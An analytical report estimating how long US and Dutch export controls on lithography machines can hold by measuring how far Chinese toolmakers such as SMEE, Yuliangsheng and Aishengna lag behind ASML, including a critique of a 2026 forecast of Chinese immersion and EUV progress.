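# Using SMEE's lag behind ASML to estimate how long chip export controls can hold

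## What lithography machines do and what the controls deny China

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is a Chinese maker of lithography machines, the tools that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It was founded in 2002 to give China its own supply of these machines. To do that, it would have to replace the Dutch company ASML, which has about 99% of the market for immersion machines, the tools that print most of the fine layers in modern chips. ASML is also the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest layers.

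The United States and the Netherlands restrict what ASML may sell to China. Analysts often reason that if China cannot make the machines that print AI chips, controls on those machines should work for about as long as its toolmakers need to catch up. Khan and Flynn (2020) made an early version of this argument in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They argued that China could not replace essential imported equipment, so a joint refusal to sell would keep it from running advanced chip factories "for the foreseeable future". Six years later, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* tried to estimate when China might catch up.

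China already owns many ASML machines, it can still buy certain models, and its engineers can use a coarse machine to make finer chips than the machine's specifications suggest. The reasoning would be close to a tautology if lithography machines were instead a single thing that China either had or lacked.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To make one layer, the factory coats a wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and the scanner's optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The scanner then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, according to ASML's *Lithography principles*. Once the wafer is full, other tools develop the photoresist and etch away or add material, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. This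 cycle repeats dozens of times, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024).

One formula, the Rayleigh criterion, sets how fine the pattern can be:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and half-pitch is half of that, which equals the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 represents the rest of the process, including the photoresist and mask design. Engineers try hard to lower it, and ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

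Here are the formula's results for three classes of machine at k1 = 0.28, a demanding value. ArF stands for argon fluoride, the gas in the laser.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ArF | 193nm | 0.93 | about 58nm | about 116nm |
| Immersion ArF | 193nm | 1.35 | about 40nm | about 80nm |
| EUV | 13.5nm | 0.33 | about 11.5nm | about 23nm |

The two ArF machines use the same light. Together with an older type that uses krypton fluoride (KrF) light at 248nm, they make up deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. A dry machine has air between the last lens and the wafer, which limits the NA to at most 1. An immersion machine has a film of water there instead, which raises that limit and makes the pattern about 30% finer. ASML lists a resolution of 38nm for one of its immersion machines, close to the table's 40nm. That resolution corresponds to a k1 of about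 0.27.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography cuts the wavelength fourteenfold, but it requires changing almost everything else in the machine. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, and it makes the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, as VerWey describes. The mirrors have a much lower NA than an immersion lens, which offsets some of the gain from the shorter wavelength, but the half-pitch is still about three and a half times finer.

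### How a "28nm" machine helps make 7nm chips

Reports on China's newest immersion scanners usually call them 28nm machines. A 28nm machine is one that can print each layer of a 28nm-generation chip with a single exposure. "28nm" is a node, an industry label for a generation of chip process, and node names stopped matching any measured dimension long ago. The number cannot be a half-pitch, because an immersion machine would need a k1 of about 0.20, below the physical limit, to print 28nm lines in one exposure.

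The 7nm label is just as loose. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 analysis by the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives a pitch of 40nm for the tightest metal lines in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's 7nm process. The table gives a pitch of 80nm for immersion. The tightest lines in a 7nm chip are therefore half as far apart as an immersion machine can print in a single exposure, so the factory has to use multiple patterning.

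One way to do that is to split the layer between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Any error in placing the second exposure makes one gap too wide and its neighbour too narrow.

The other method needs only one exposure to set the lines. The factory prints them far apart, coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then removes the lines. This leaves two walls of film for each original line, at half the original pitch. Repeating the process gives four walls per line, at a quarter of the original pitch. This is self-aligned quadruple patterning, and with it a 40nm pitch needs a starting pattern of only 160nm, which an immersion scanner can easily print. The walls are plain parallel lines, so the factory needs more exposures to cut them into circuits.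 SemiAnalysis describes the technique as four lithography layers that need aligning, which fits the split-mask method better.

On resolution alone, multiple patterning greatly extends what old machines can do. SemiAnalysis calculated that quadruple patterning on an immersion machine could reach the 28nm pitch of TSMC's 5nm process at a k1 of 0.39. A dry ArF machine, the kind the Chinese state assigned SMEE to build in 2002, could reach the 40nm pitch of the 7nm process at about the same k1. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that these chips are optically possible, not that a factory could make them by the million.

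An immersion machine may need three or four passes to print a layer that an EUV machine prints in one, along with extra rounds of coating and etching. Each extra pass uses scanner time that could have gone to another wafer. A subsidised factory can bear the added expense. SemiAnalysis estimated that doubling the lithography cost of a 14nm-class chip would raise the cost of the wafer by only about 19%.

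Yield, the share of chips that work, is harder to improve with money. Each added step risks ruining the wafer, and the losses multiply. If each extra step spoiled 1% of the chips (an invented figure), twenty extra steps would leave about 82% of the original yield. At 3% a step, they would leave about 54%. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, already makes 7nm chips by multiple patterning, but AI Futures Project reports that SMIC has apparently not reached a viable yield at 5nm.

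### Throughput and overlay

Two scanners with the same lens and laser can differ greatly in value to a factory if one has higher throughput, the number of wafers a scanner exposes per hour. Suppose a chip needs 40 immersion exposures. A scanner that runs at 330 wafers per hour and never stops could complete the exposures for about 200 wafers a day, or 6,000 a month. At 110 wafers per hour, it would complete about 2,000 a month, and the factory would need three scanners, with three times the floor space and maintenance, to match that output.

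Overlay is how closely one printed layer lines up with the layer below. In a 7nm chip with 20nm lines, an error of 2.5nm is an eighth of the line's width. Multiple patterning tightens the requirement because the parts of a single layer must also line up with each other.

The machine in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* processes 330 wafers per hour. Its overlay, the misalignment between layers, is 2.5nm when one machine prints a layer and a second machine prints the next. ASML sells it for "mid-critical" layers, the ones just above the most sensitive transistor layers. Writers often use these two figures as the standard when they compare Chinese machines with ASML's, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, from mid-2026, wrongly attributes them to ASML's "current flagship immersion tools". ASML has a separate line for the most demanding layers. The machine in ASML's *TWINSCAN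 NXT:2100i* has an overlay of 1.3nm on the same kind of measure, and its successor, in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i*, improves overlay on finished wafers by another 15% and throughput by 5%. Comparing a Chinese scanner with the 2.5nm figure therefore understates ASML's lead in overlay by about half.

ASML needed years of refinement to reach these numbers after the basic optics already worked. Raaijmakers (2021), in the Dutch trade magazine *Bits & Chips*, traced the company's immersion line from the NXT:1950i to the NXT:2050i. Overlay error fell from 3nm to 1nm and throughput rose from 175 to 295 wafers per hour, with the same 193nm light. EUV machines are improving in a similar way. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists throughput of 160 wafers per hour for one EUV model and 230 for the next. The newer model is still slower per pass than the NXT:2050i, but one EUV pass can replace several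 immersion passes.

A Chinese announcement that a scanner has reached "28nm" describes the scanner's resolution, but not how many wafers it can expose per hour or how accurately it aligns each layer with the one beneath.

### The controls, step by step

The restrictions arrived piecemeal, from two governments that did not always agree.

- July 2019: the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence for an EUV machine that SMIC was to receive, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Khan and Flynn call it a decision not to renew the licence. The result is the same on either account: ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, notes.
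- December 2020: the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters may supply only under licence. The listing cut SMIC off from equipment that only chips of 10nm and below require.
- October 2022: with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department restricted advanced computing chips and certain chipmaking equipment. CSIS points out that some of these controls covered China as a whole, where earlier ones had named individual companies.
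- 16 December 2022: SMEE itself went on the Entity List, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022). The stated reason was that SMEE had obtained, or tried to obtain, American goods that would help China modernise its armed forces. Suppliers now need a licence to send SMEE anything that falls under US export rules, and officials start from a presumption of refusal.
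- 1 September 2023: the Netherlands began to require a licence for the NXT:2000i and every later immersion machine, as set out in ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). The Dutch government later withdrew part of a licence it had granted for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).
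- October 2023: the United States, acting alone, restricted two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, on the argument that they contain some US parts. The account in XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters text, adds that Dutch members of parliament questioned what this meant for their country's sovereignty. The restriction applied only to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories.
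- 7 September 2024: the Netherlands took over the licensing of those two models. ASML called this a "technical change" in ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) and left its financial outlook as it was.

Most of these measures keep finished machines away from chipmakers. SMEE's listing and part of the October 2022 rules also restrict what toolmakers can get from abroad, so they affect how fast those toolmakers can catch up. According to CSIS, before October 2022 it was generally legal for foreign firms to sell critical components and expert advice to Chinese equipment makers. A forecast that extends SMEE's earlier pace therefore relies on progress it made with that help.

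China can still buy ASML's 1980 series. AI Futures Project identifies the NXT:1980Di as the immersion machine that remains available to Chinese buyers, under Dutch licence and subject to the limits on particular factories. The 2023 Dutch rules did not cover dry ArF and KrF machines. Despite its title, *EUV Lithography System* (2015) announced the 1980Di, an immersion scanner. It says ASML designed the machine for multiple patterning, with a throughput of 275 wafers per hour and an overlay of 2nm. AI Futures Project counts it as capable of 7nm production. A US bill, the MATCH Act, would block these sales, but Congress had not passed it by 26 November, when *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reported on it. ASML still expected China to provide about a fifth of its sales for the year.

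### Two meanings of "hold"

In one sense, the controls hold as long as China cannot get the machines. By this definition, they have held completely for EUV, and since about the start of 2024 for the best immersion models. They stop holding when a Chinese company builds an equivalent machine that factories use in steady commercial production. SMEE's lag behind ASML is directly relevant to estimating when that will happen.

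Or they may mean that China cannot make many AI chips. This is usually the policy's aim, and it can fail even while China is still denied the machines. SemiAnalysis argued in early 2023 that SMIC alone had over a hundred DUV machines and could make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7nm by moving them from older products. That is about 1,000 wafers a month per machine, far below the idealised 6,000 above, so the estimate does not depend on the machines running perfectly. Its weak point is the assumption that enough of them have the resolution and overlay for 7nm. China has also kept buying DUV machines. It imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024, by AI Futures Project's count, and CSIS found signs that many of the tools China had were still uninstalled in 2024.

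In 2020, Khan and Flynn expected China's imported machines to wear out, so that a ban on new ones would eventually limit its chip production. How soon that happens depends on spare parts and servicing, which have little to do with SMEE's progress.

Conversely, a Chinese firm might produce a working immersion scanner, ending the denial of that class of machine, but build so few, or such slow ones, that the number of AI chips barely increases. The effect also depends on the type of machine. In AI Futures Project's account, domestic immersion machines would let China make more AI chips of roughly the present quality, while domestic EUV machines would let it make better ones.

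## Establishing what SMEE and its successors can make

To estimate SMEE's lag, an analyst first has to know the best machine SMEE can make today, which is hard to find out. SMEE does not publish the financial figures that listed Chinese toolmakers do, so CSIS left it out of a comparison of their research spending. Its customers rarely comment. Outsiders mostly rely on company statements, procurement notices and leaks to journalists, and some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

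### A ladder of evidence

It helps to sort the evidence for a new lithography machine into seven rungs, weakest first.

1. Patent. Someone has worked on a design, but need not have built anything. Huawei filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022 and SMEE has several, yet neither sells an EUV machine.
2. Announcement. The maker, an investor or a local official says that the machine exists.
3. Official acceptance. Reviewers for the state funder certify that the project met its targets. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that home-grown lithography was "examined and verified by academics, not industrial engineers", a remark that AI Futures Project quotes. No chipmaker, the executive added, had dared to switch such a machine on in its factory.
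4. Delivery. The machine has reached a customer, though it may not work there.
5. Factory trial. The chipmaker's own engineers run wafers through it, usually for undemanding products, and report the faults to the maker.
6. Production wafers. The chipmaker sells the chips, so every fault costs it money.
7. Repeat orders. A chipmaker that already knows the machine's faults pays for more.

The higher the rung, the more someone loses if the machine is bad. A patent costs little, but a chipmaker that uses a poor scanner in production ruins wafers it could have sold.

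The source of a claim also matters. A company's announcement that its scanner has processed production wafers is not sufficient evidence without confirmation from a customer or some other outsider.

CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains why announcements from China call for particular skepticism. Local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's money and recognition, and good news helps them win both. The paper's example is Xizhi, an electron-beam machine that the Hangzhou city government unveiled with a claimed line width of 8nm. Chinese media presented it as an alternative to ASML's machines, but an electron beam draws a pattern point by point, which is far too slow for mass-producing chips.

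### SMEE's machines and the programmes that paid for them

In 2002, the 863 Program, a state fund for high technology, made SMEE its main contractor for a dry ArF scanner. According to AI Futures Project, the effort produced no DUV machine. The state tried again in 2008 with the 02 Special Project, one of the "mega projects" that grew out of a 2006 national science plan.

SMEE introduced two machines around 2011. One was a KrF tool that brought in about $50 million, so it at least reached customers, but SMEE dropped it because there were too few repeat orders.

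The other was the SSA600, an ArF scanner for 90nm chips. It is a dry tool, though some online reference works call it an immersion tool. The state had commissioned a dry machine, chipmakers elsewhere made 90nm chips without immersion, and AI Futures Project found no evidence that SMEE has ever produced a commercial immersion scanner. AI Futures Project in one passage describes sales of the 90nm system as negligible, and in another finds no evidence that SMEE has shipped a dry ArF tool. Either way, 15 years after the prototype, there is no public sign of a chipmaker using the SSA600 in production.

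Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* includes an anecdote that supports the same conclusion. An executive at a Chinese equipment company saw an SMEE machine at a client chipmaker and asked how it was performing. The client replied that it had been there for a year and still did not work properly. The account is secondhand, both people are unnamed, and neither identified the model, so it is weak evidence by itself.

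SMEE has had lasting sales only with i-line machines, which use the oldest of the light sources, and CSIS puts its share of the world market for them at 4%. Most buyers seem to have used SMEE's tools for packaging, where finished chips get their outer connections, rather than for patterning the chip itself (front-end work).

China has advanced much more slowly in lithography than Beijing's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for. CSIS lists three lithography targets from the plan: Chinese makers were to supply half of the country's 90nm machines before 2020, produce immersion machines before 2025 and produce EUV machines before 2030. SMEE's negligible 90nm sales mean China missed the 2020 target almost completely. The immersion deadline passed months before the first report of a Chinese immersion scanner on trial in a factory. The EUV deadline is still ahead, but the target sets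 no quantity, so officials could declare it met once Chinese makers produce a single machine.

In May 2024 the government launched the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) and a focus on the lithography supply chain. Nikkei Asia reports that officials expect it to attract another 1.38 trillion yuan of private investment. Lack of money probably does not explain SMEE's record, though. The state also supported Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools, and the combined revenue of the country's top five toolmakers has grown by 473% since 2019. Lithography is the only step in chipmaking for which Nikkei Asia found no Chinese company that might challenge the global leaders.

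SMEE aims to meet the immersion target with the SSA800, a scanner for 28nm chips. AI Futures Project judged in June 2026 that it existed "mostly in statements and industry rumors". But SMEE said at a 2026 trade fair that its 28nm immersion system was in the last stage of customer validation, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). TrendForce took this from a post on East Money, a Chinese financial website. If the post is right, the SSA800 is in a factory trial. The public evidence for that is a second-hand report of SMEE's own announcement.

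### Two false signals

In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder wrote online that the company had developed a 28nm machine. The post soon disappeared, but the news had already spread abroad.

The announcement came from a party with a financial stake in SMEE, and it named no customer. Its deletion proves little, because the shareholder may have been wrong or may have revealed something SMEE wanted to keep quiet. Better evidence is that more than two years later, SMEE itself was reportedly still describing the machine as under validation. So even on a generous reading, the shareholder had announced a prototype at the start of a long trial.

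In the second case, people misread a real purchase, which is much better evidence than a post. In December 2025 China's Ministry of Science and Technology announced a 110 million yuan contract for an SMEE lithography machine, model SSC800/10. Readers saw the "800", thought of the SSA800 and wrongly concluded that the 28nm scanner had arrived.

TrendForce then reported that the machine was probably a KrF system. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) gives its resolution as 110nm. SMEE's own labels have since made the KrF identification almost certain. In November 2026 the company exhibited the SSC800 as a KrF machine and the SSB800 as an i-line machine, and the third letter appears to give the light source, with A for ArF, B for i-line and C for KrF. The contract was good evidence of a sale, but the machine was two generations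 older than the one people had in mind. The buyer was also a ministry, so the purchase does not show that any chipmaker wanted the machine.

### What SMEE claimed in November 2026

SMEE showed the two dry scanners, as transparent cutaway models, at an import fair in Shanghai in early November. According to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国新一代光刻机模型亮相第九届中国进博会* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of the Russian agency Sputnik, SMEE described them on its own WeChat account. It said that:

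- Chinese suppliers make more than 90% of the key components;
- the machines are in volume production, and several have run stably for a long time at leading Chinese logic and memory factories;
- those machines have supported the processing of more than 10 million wafers and are available over 92% of the time;
- their imaging matches that of comparable foreign machines, while overlay and throughput are still catching up.

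If all this is true, SMEE's dry scanners have processed production wafers. That seems hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's finding five months earlier that SMEE had failed to break into front-end work.

The two accounts may be closer than they look, because a small fleet could reach SMEE's figure of 10 million wafers and still look negligible beside the hundreds of foreign scanners in Chinese factories. If a dry scanner exposes 100 wafers an hour (an assumed figure) and runs 92% of the time, it makes about 800,000 exposures a year. At that rate, a dozen scanners would pass 10 million in just over a year, and four would do it in a little over three years. SMEE did not say when the count began, or whether a wafer that goes through the same machine five times counts once or five times.

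SMEE named no customers, so its claims remain unverified. But they are more specific than the shareholder's post, and a chipmaker could contradict them. It is reasonable to believe that some Chinese factories now use SMEE's dry machines for undemanding layers, but to doubt that many do.

The platform SMEE described is for i-line and KrF lithography, not immersion, and ASML shipped its first KrF machine in 1991. The Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 nevertheless reported the news under a headline that begins "Major breakthrough!" (*重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相*, 2026).

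### Why SMEE alone no longer marks China's position

In 2025 SMEE moved its packaging business, the part that made money, into a new company called AMIES, and kept the front-end work. We could therefore learn little about Chinese lithography from a fall in SMEE's sales after 2025, or about front-end scanners from AMIES's sales.

Some people in the industry also seem to have stopped treating SMEE as the national champion. AI Futures Project cites an article by prominent Chinese academics and by executives of companies including the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC. They wrote that how to create China's ASML is an urgent question that needs a government plan, which suggests they don't think SMEE is close to filling that role.

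#### Yuliangsheng

Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology, which was probably founded in 2022, overtook SMEE. Its parent is SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker that AI Futures Project describes as a spin-out from the telecoms and chip-design group Huawei. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Nikkei Asia's sources say that SMEE gave Yuliangsheng staff and technical help.

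In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28nm immersion scanner, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. A year later it reported that Huawei was also testing the machine on its own lines, and that Yuliangsheng was to make 12 by the end of 2026. Summaries of the later report differ on what the machine is being used to make. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* reports that SMIC is already using multiple patterning on it to make 7nm-class chips. TrendForce reports that the trials are on simpler chips, with advanced AI chips as the eventual goal. TrendForce's version is easier to believe, since chipmakers normally start a new scanner on chips they can risk ruining.

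Several unnamed sources, speaking over two years, say Yuliangsheng's machine is in a factory trial. There is no comparable evidence for any SMEE immersion scanner. SMIC has bought some of the machines but still relies on ASML's for production. Techzine reports that UBS, an investment bank, places Chinese lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004.

The machine may not be entirely Chinese. It reportedly uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Sources told the Financial Times that such lenses can turn up on China's second-hand market. A scanner with salvaged lenses shows that Yuliangsheng's engineers can assemble a working system, but they cannot build a hundred that way.

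The trial is also weaker evidence that the machine is any good than it would have been ten years ago. While Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's machines freely, they had little reason to put up with a domestic one, so the SSA600's failure to sell partly reflects the competition. Now the controls and the state both push them towards domestic tools. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have accepted significant yield losses from domestic equipment and carried on with their trials. This helps the toolmakers get their machines into working factories and learn from the faults, but it also makes even a repeat order weaker evidence of quality.

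#### Aishengna

In late July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people who said that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong. Two days later Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a report that The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

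Reuters got the name from a single person, who asked not to be identified. That person is also its only source for the claim that Aishengna took in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and for the judgement that the machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's. Company records add some support, showing that Aishengna was established in August 2023, has registered capital of seven billion yuan from two state-owned shareholders, and shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng. The shared address is consistent with a merger of teams but does not prove one, and it does not confirm that SMEE was involved.

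Reports since then do not quite agree.

| Report (2026) | Basis | Maker | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 27 July | Two unnamed people | Not named | About 5 in 2026, about 20 in 2027 |
| Reuters in The Straits Times, 29 July | One unnamed person, plus company records | Aishengna | Repeats the plan above, with delivery still to come |
| Financial Times, September | Several unnamed people | Yuliangsheng | 12 by the end of 2026 |

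A day after Reuters's report, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) made the stronger claim that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines.

For 2026, five to 12 machines is a safer estimate than the combined total of 17, with all of them planned and none confirmed in production use. If Aishengna did absorb Yuliangsheng's team, both figures may describe the same production line, with the September report giving a newer and higher target. If the reported merger did not happen, China has two immersion programmes.

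Either number is low for "mass production". ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so five would be 4% of its output and 12 would be 9%. ASML intends to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027. If its shipments grow as much, Aishengna's 20 machines would be about 12% of ASML's total that year. JP Morgan analysts cautioned that making a handful of immersion tools is different from making tools fit for high-volume manufacturing.

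If the Reuters source is right, some of SMEE's engineers now work on a machine that does not carry SMEE's name, so SMEE's product list would understate what China can make. The best available marker of China's capability is an immersion scanner on trial at SMIC.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that a separate, secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, with Huawei coordinating the companies and institutes involved. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the prototype ran and generated EUV light but had not made a working chip.

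The prototype's builders used parts from old ASML machines and others bought through intermediaries and second-hand markets. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and copy them, and earn bonuses when they put one back together. People in the project told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* reports that the official target is to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the work think 2030 is more realistic.

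The prototype is still below delivery on the ladder because it has no customer. Besides generating light, the machine must carry it through a series of mirrors without losing too much, and then place the pattern accurately on wafer after wafer.

WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography. Evidence for the programme therefore no longer comes only from leaks, but Yu gave no new information about how well the prototype works.

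That month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex also showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source with a claimed 90% Chinese content. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) estimates that it is three to five years from mass production and names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Each exposure needs a set dose of light, so a weaker source makes the scanner slower.

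## Turning the gap into a date

### Calendar lag and time to catch up

The simplest measure of the gap is the calendar lag, which is the number of years between ASML reaching a milestone and a Chinese firm reaching it. The dates below come from AI Futures Project, except the last Chinese date, which comes from the July 2026 reports on Aishengna.

| Milestone | ASML | China | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
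| First KrF scanner | 1991, shipped | 2011, sold by SMEE | 20 years |
| First dry ArF scanner | 1998, shipped | 2011, SMEE prototype | 13 years |
| First immersion scanner | 2004, shipped | 2026, reported start of production | 22 years |

The 13-year lag in the dry ArF row compares a machine ASML sold with one SMEE only prototyped, so it isn't good evidence that SMEE was catching up. There is no public sign that China has produced a dry ArF scanner that chipmakers buy in quantity. Measured by that milestone, the lag is already 28 years and still growing.

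A 22-year lag in immersion does not mean that China needs 22 more years. The lag records how late China arrived at a point ASML passed long ago. The time to catch up depends on how far off the next milestone is and how fast China moves towards it. Suppose the milestone is a match for the NXT:1980Di, the 7nm-capable scanner that ASML brought out in 2015, 11 years after its first immersion machine. Then, counting from 2026:

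years to wait = 11 ÷ China's speed relative to ASML's

At ASML's pace, China would have its equivalent machine in 2037, after a wait of 11 years, and would still be 22 years behind. At twice that pace, China would have it in about 2031 or 2032. The wait would be 22 years only if China moved half as fast as ASML did.

This works because the milestone is fixed. A Chinese factory that cannot buy ASML's best machines needs only a scanner good enough to print its chips. A company hoping to win ASML's customers in Taiwan or Korea would have to match whatever ASML was selling at the time. China would never reach that standard at ASML's pace, and would need 22 years even at double the pace.

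### The June 2026 forecast

AI Futures Project wrote its forecast with another publication, The Substrate. They chose a demanding milestone, the large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7nm production, and estimated its date in two ways.

The industry method counts the years the world's chip industry took to get from early DUV lithography to 7nm production, and adds those years to a corresponding date in SMEE's history. SMEE stands in for the whole Chinese industry because the state's industrial plans shaped SMEE's work.

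In the product method, the forecasters match the best available Chinese machine to the ASML machine it resembles. They chose Yuliangsheng's 28nm prototype and judged it similar to ASML's systems of about 2007. They then added the time ASML and its customers took to advance from those systems.

| Method | Starting point abroad | Years to the milestone | Starting point in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
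| Industry, early | 1988, first DUV research tool | 30 | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| Industry, late | 1991, ASML's first KrF scanner | 27 | 2011, SMEE's first KrF scanner | 2038 |
| Product, early | 2007, comparable ASML systems | 8 | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2033 |
| Product, late | 2007, comparable ASML systems | 11 | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2036 |

In three of the rows, the count ends in 2018, when TSMC began commercial 7nm production with immersion machines. In the early product row, it ends in 2015, the year of ASML's NXT:1980Di.

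Each result amounts to a date from ASML's history plus a calendar lag: 2018 + 14, 2018 + 20, 2015 + 18 and 2018 + 18. Both methods turn the lag into a date by assuming that it stays constant. The record gives this assumption some support. China's lag was 20 years at KrF and is 22 at immersion, so China took 15 years to get from one to the other, compared with 13 for ASML. But these are only two data points, from two different Chinese companies, and SMEE dropped the KrF machine.

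For EUV, the milestone is large-scale commercial production at 5nm, which TSMC reached in 2020, 23 years after American companies and laboratories formed the EUV LLC research consortium. Adding 23 years to 2015, when Made in China 2025 set EUV as a goal, gives 2038, while starting from 2021, when Huawei took a central role in China's chip equipment effort, gives 2044. The product method compares the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, and gives 2037 to 2039.

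The forecasters anchor on the mid-2030s for immersion and the late 2030s for EUV. They argue that anyone who predicts either in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

### Testing the arithmetic

The industry method is sensitive to its starting dates. Pairing SMEE's founding with the 27-year interval and its first KrF scanner with the 30-year interval widens the range to 2029–2041. The forecasters have a good reason not to do this, because their pairings match the two companies' early starts with each other and their first sales with each other.

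Their early pair is only a loose match, though. Nikon delivered a research machine to chip factories in 1988, while SMEE had no machine in 2002. The forecasters also concede that ASML grew out of an existing effort at Philips, with research from the 1980s behind it, while SMEE started more from scratch. Both differences suggest that this method should give a date later than 2032.

A bigger problem is that the 2032 estimate doesn't depend on anything SMEE did after 2002. It would be the same if SMEE had sold a hundred immersion scanners by 2015 or had gone bankrupt. The product method deserves more weight because new evidence about Chinese machines changes its result.

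But the product method depends on a judgement about a machine that few outsiders have seen, and each year of error in that judgement moves the forecast by a year. Analysts at UBS suggest that China in 2026 is instead where ASML was in 2004. If so, China would have an equivalent of the NXT:1980Di in 2037 and large-scale 7nm production in 2040, four years later than AI Futures Project's product dates.

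That calculation relies heavily on the UBS comparison, which the analysts based on patents for light sources and laser subsystems, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. A patent is weak evidence of a working scanner. It is also unclear which technology the analysts meant. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* applies the comparison to EUV, but the article applies it to lithography in general. ASML began mass-producing EUV machines about 15 years after 2004. If the comparison is about EUV, it implies that China would reach mass production in about 2041, well within AI Futures Project's range.

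AI Futures Project also calls the midpoint of each range a median, and Tom's Hardware repeated its 2035 figure as one. A median forecast is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, so calculating it requires a probability for each year. The midpoint of two scenarios equals the median only if early and late surprises are equally likely. They probably aren't, since a project can run decades late or fail but can't finish before today. The range 2032–2038 likewise has no known probability of containing the actual date.

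The reference class, the set of past cases behind a base rate, is also narrow, since it contains only ASML, the company that won. ASML's share of the immersion market is so large that the forecasters left out Nikon, the only other maker. Nikon knows how to build immersion scanners, yet it sold only 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware. Nikon and Canon both failed to turn EUV technology into reliable commercial production. A forecast based on ASML alone leaves out the chance that a Chinese firm builds a working scanner but fails to make it a commercial success. The controls reduce that risk somewhat, because they protect a Chinese maker from competition with ASML.

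SMEE could also move faster than ASML did. ASML had little reason to rush out a 7nm-capable scanner before chipmakers had a 7nm process to use it in, whereas China's chipmakers want one now.

### Faster or slower than ASML

China's speed affects the estimate more than any of these starting dates does. In the product method, a pace 50% faster than ASML's would bring the range forward to about 2030–2032, while half ASML's pace would push it back to 2041–2047. AI Futures Project lists reasons to expect a faster or a slower pace but does not quantify them.

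The best reason to expect a faster pace is that China knows what works. ASML tried liquid xenon as fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin, and a Chinese team can go straight to tin. Chinese engineers can also learn by taking apart and reassembling imported DUV machines.

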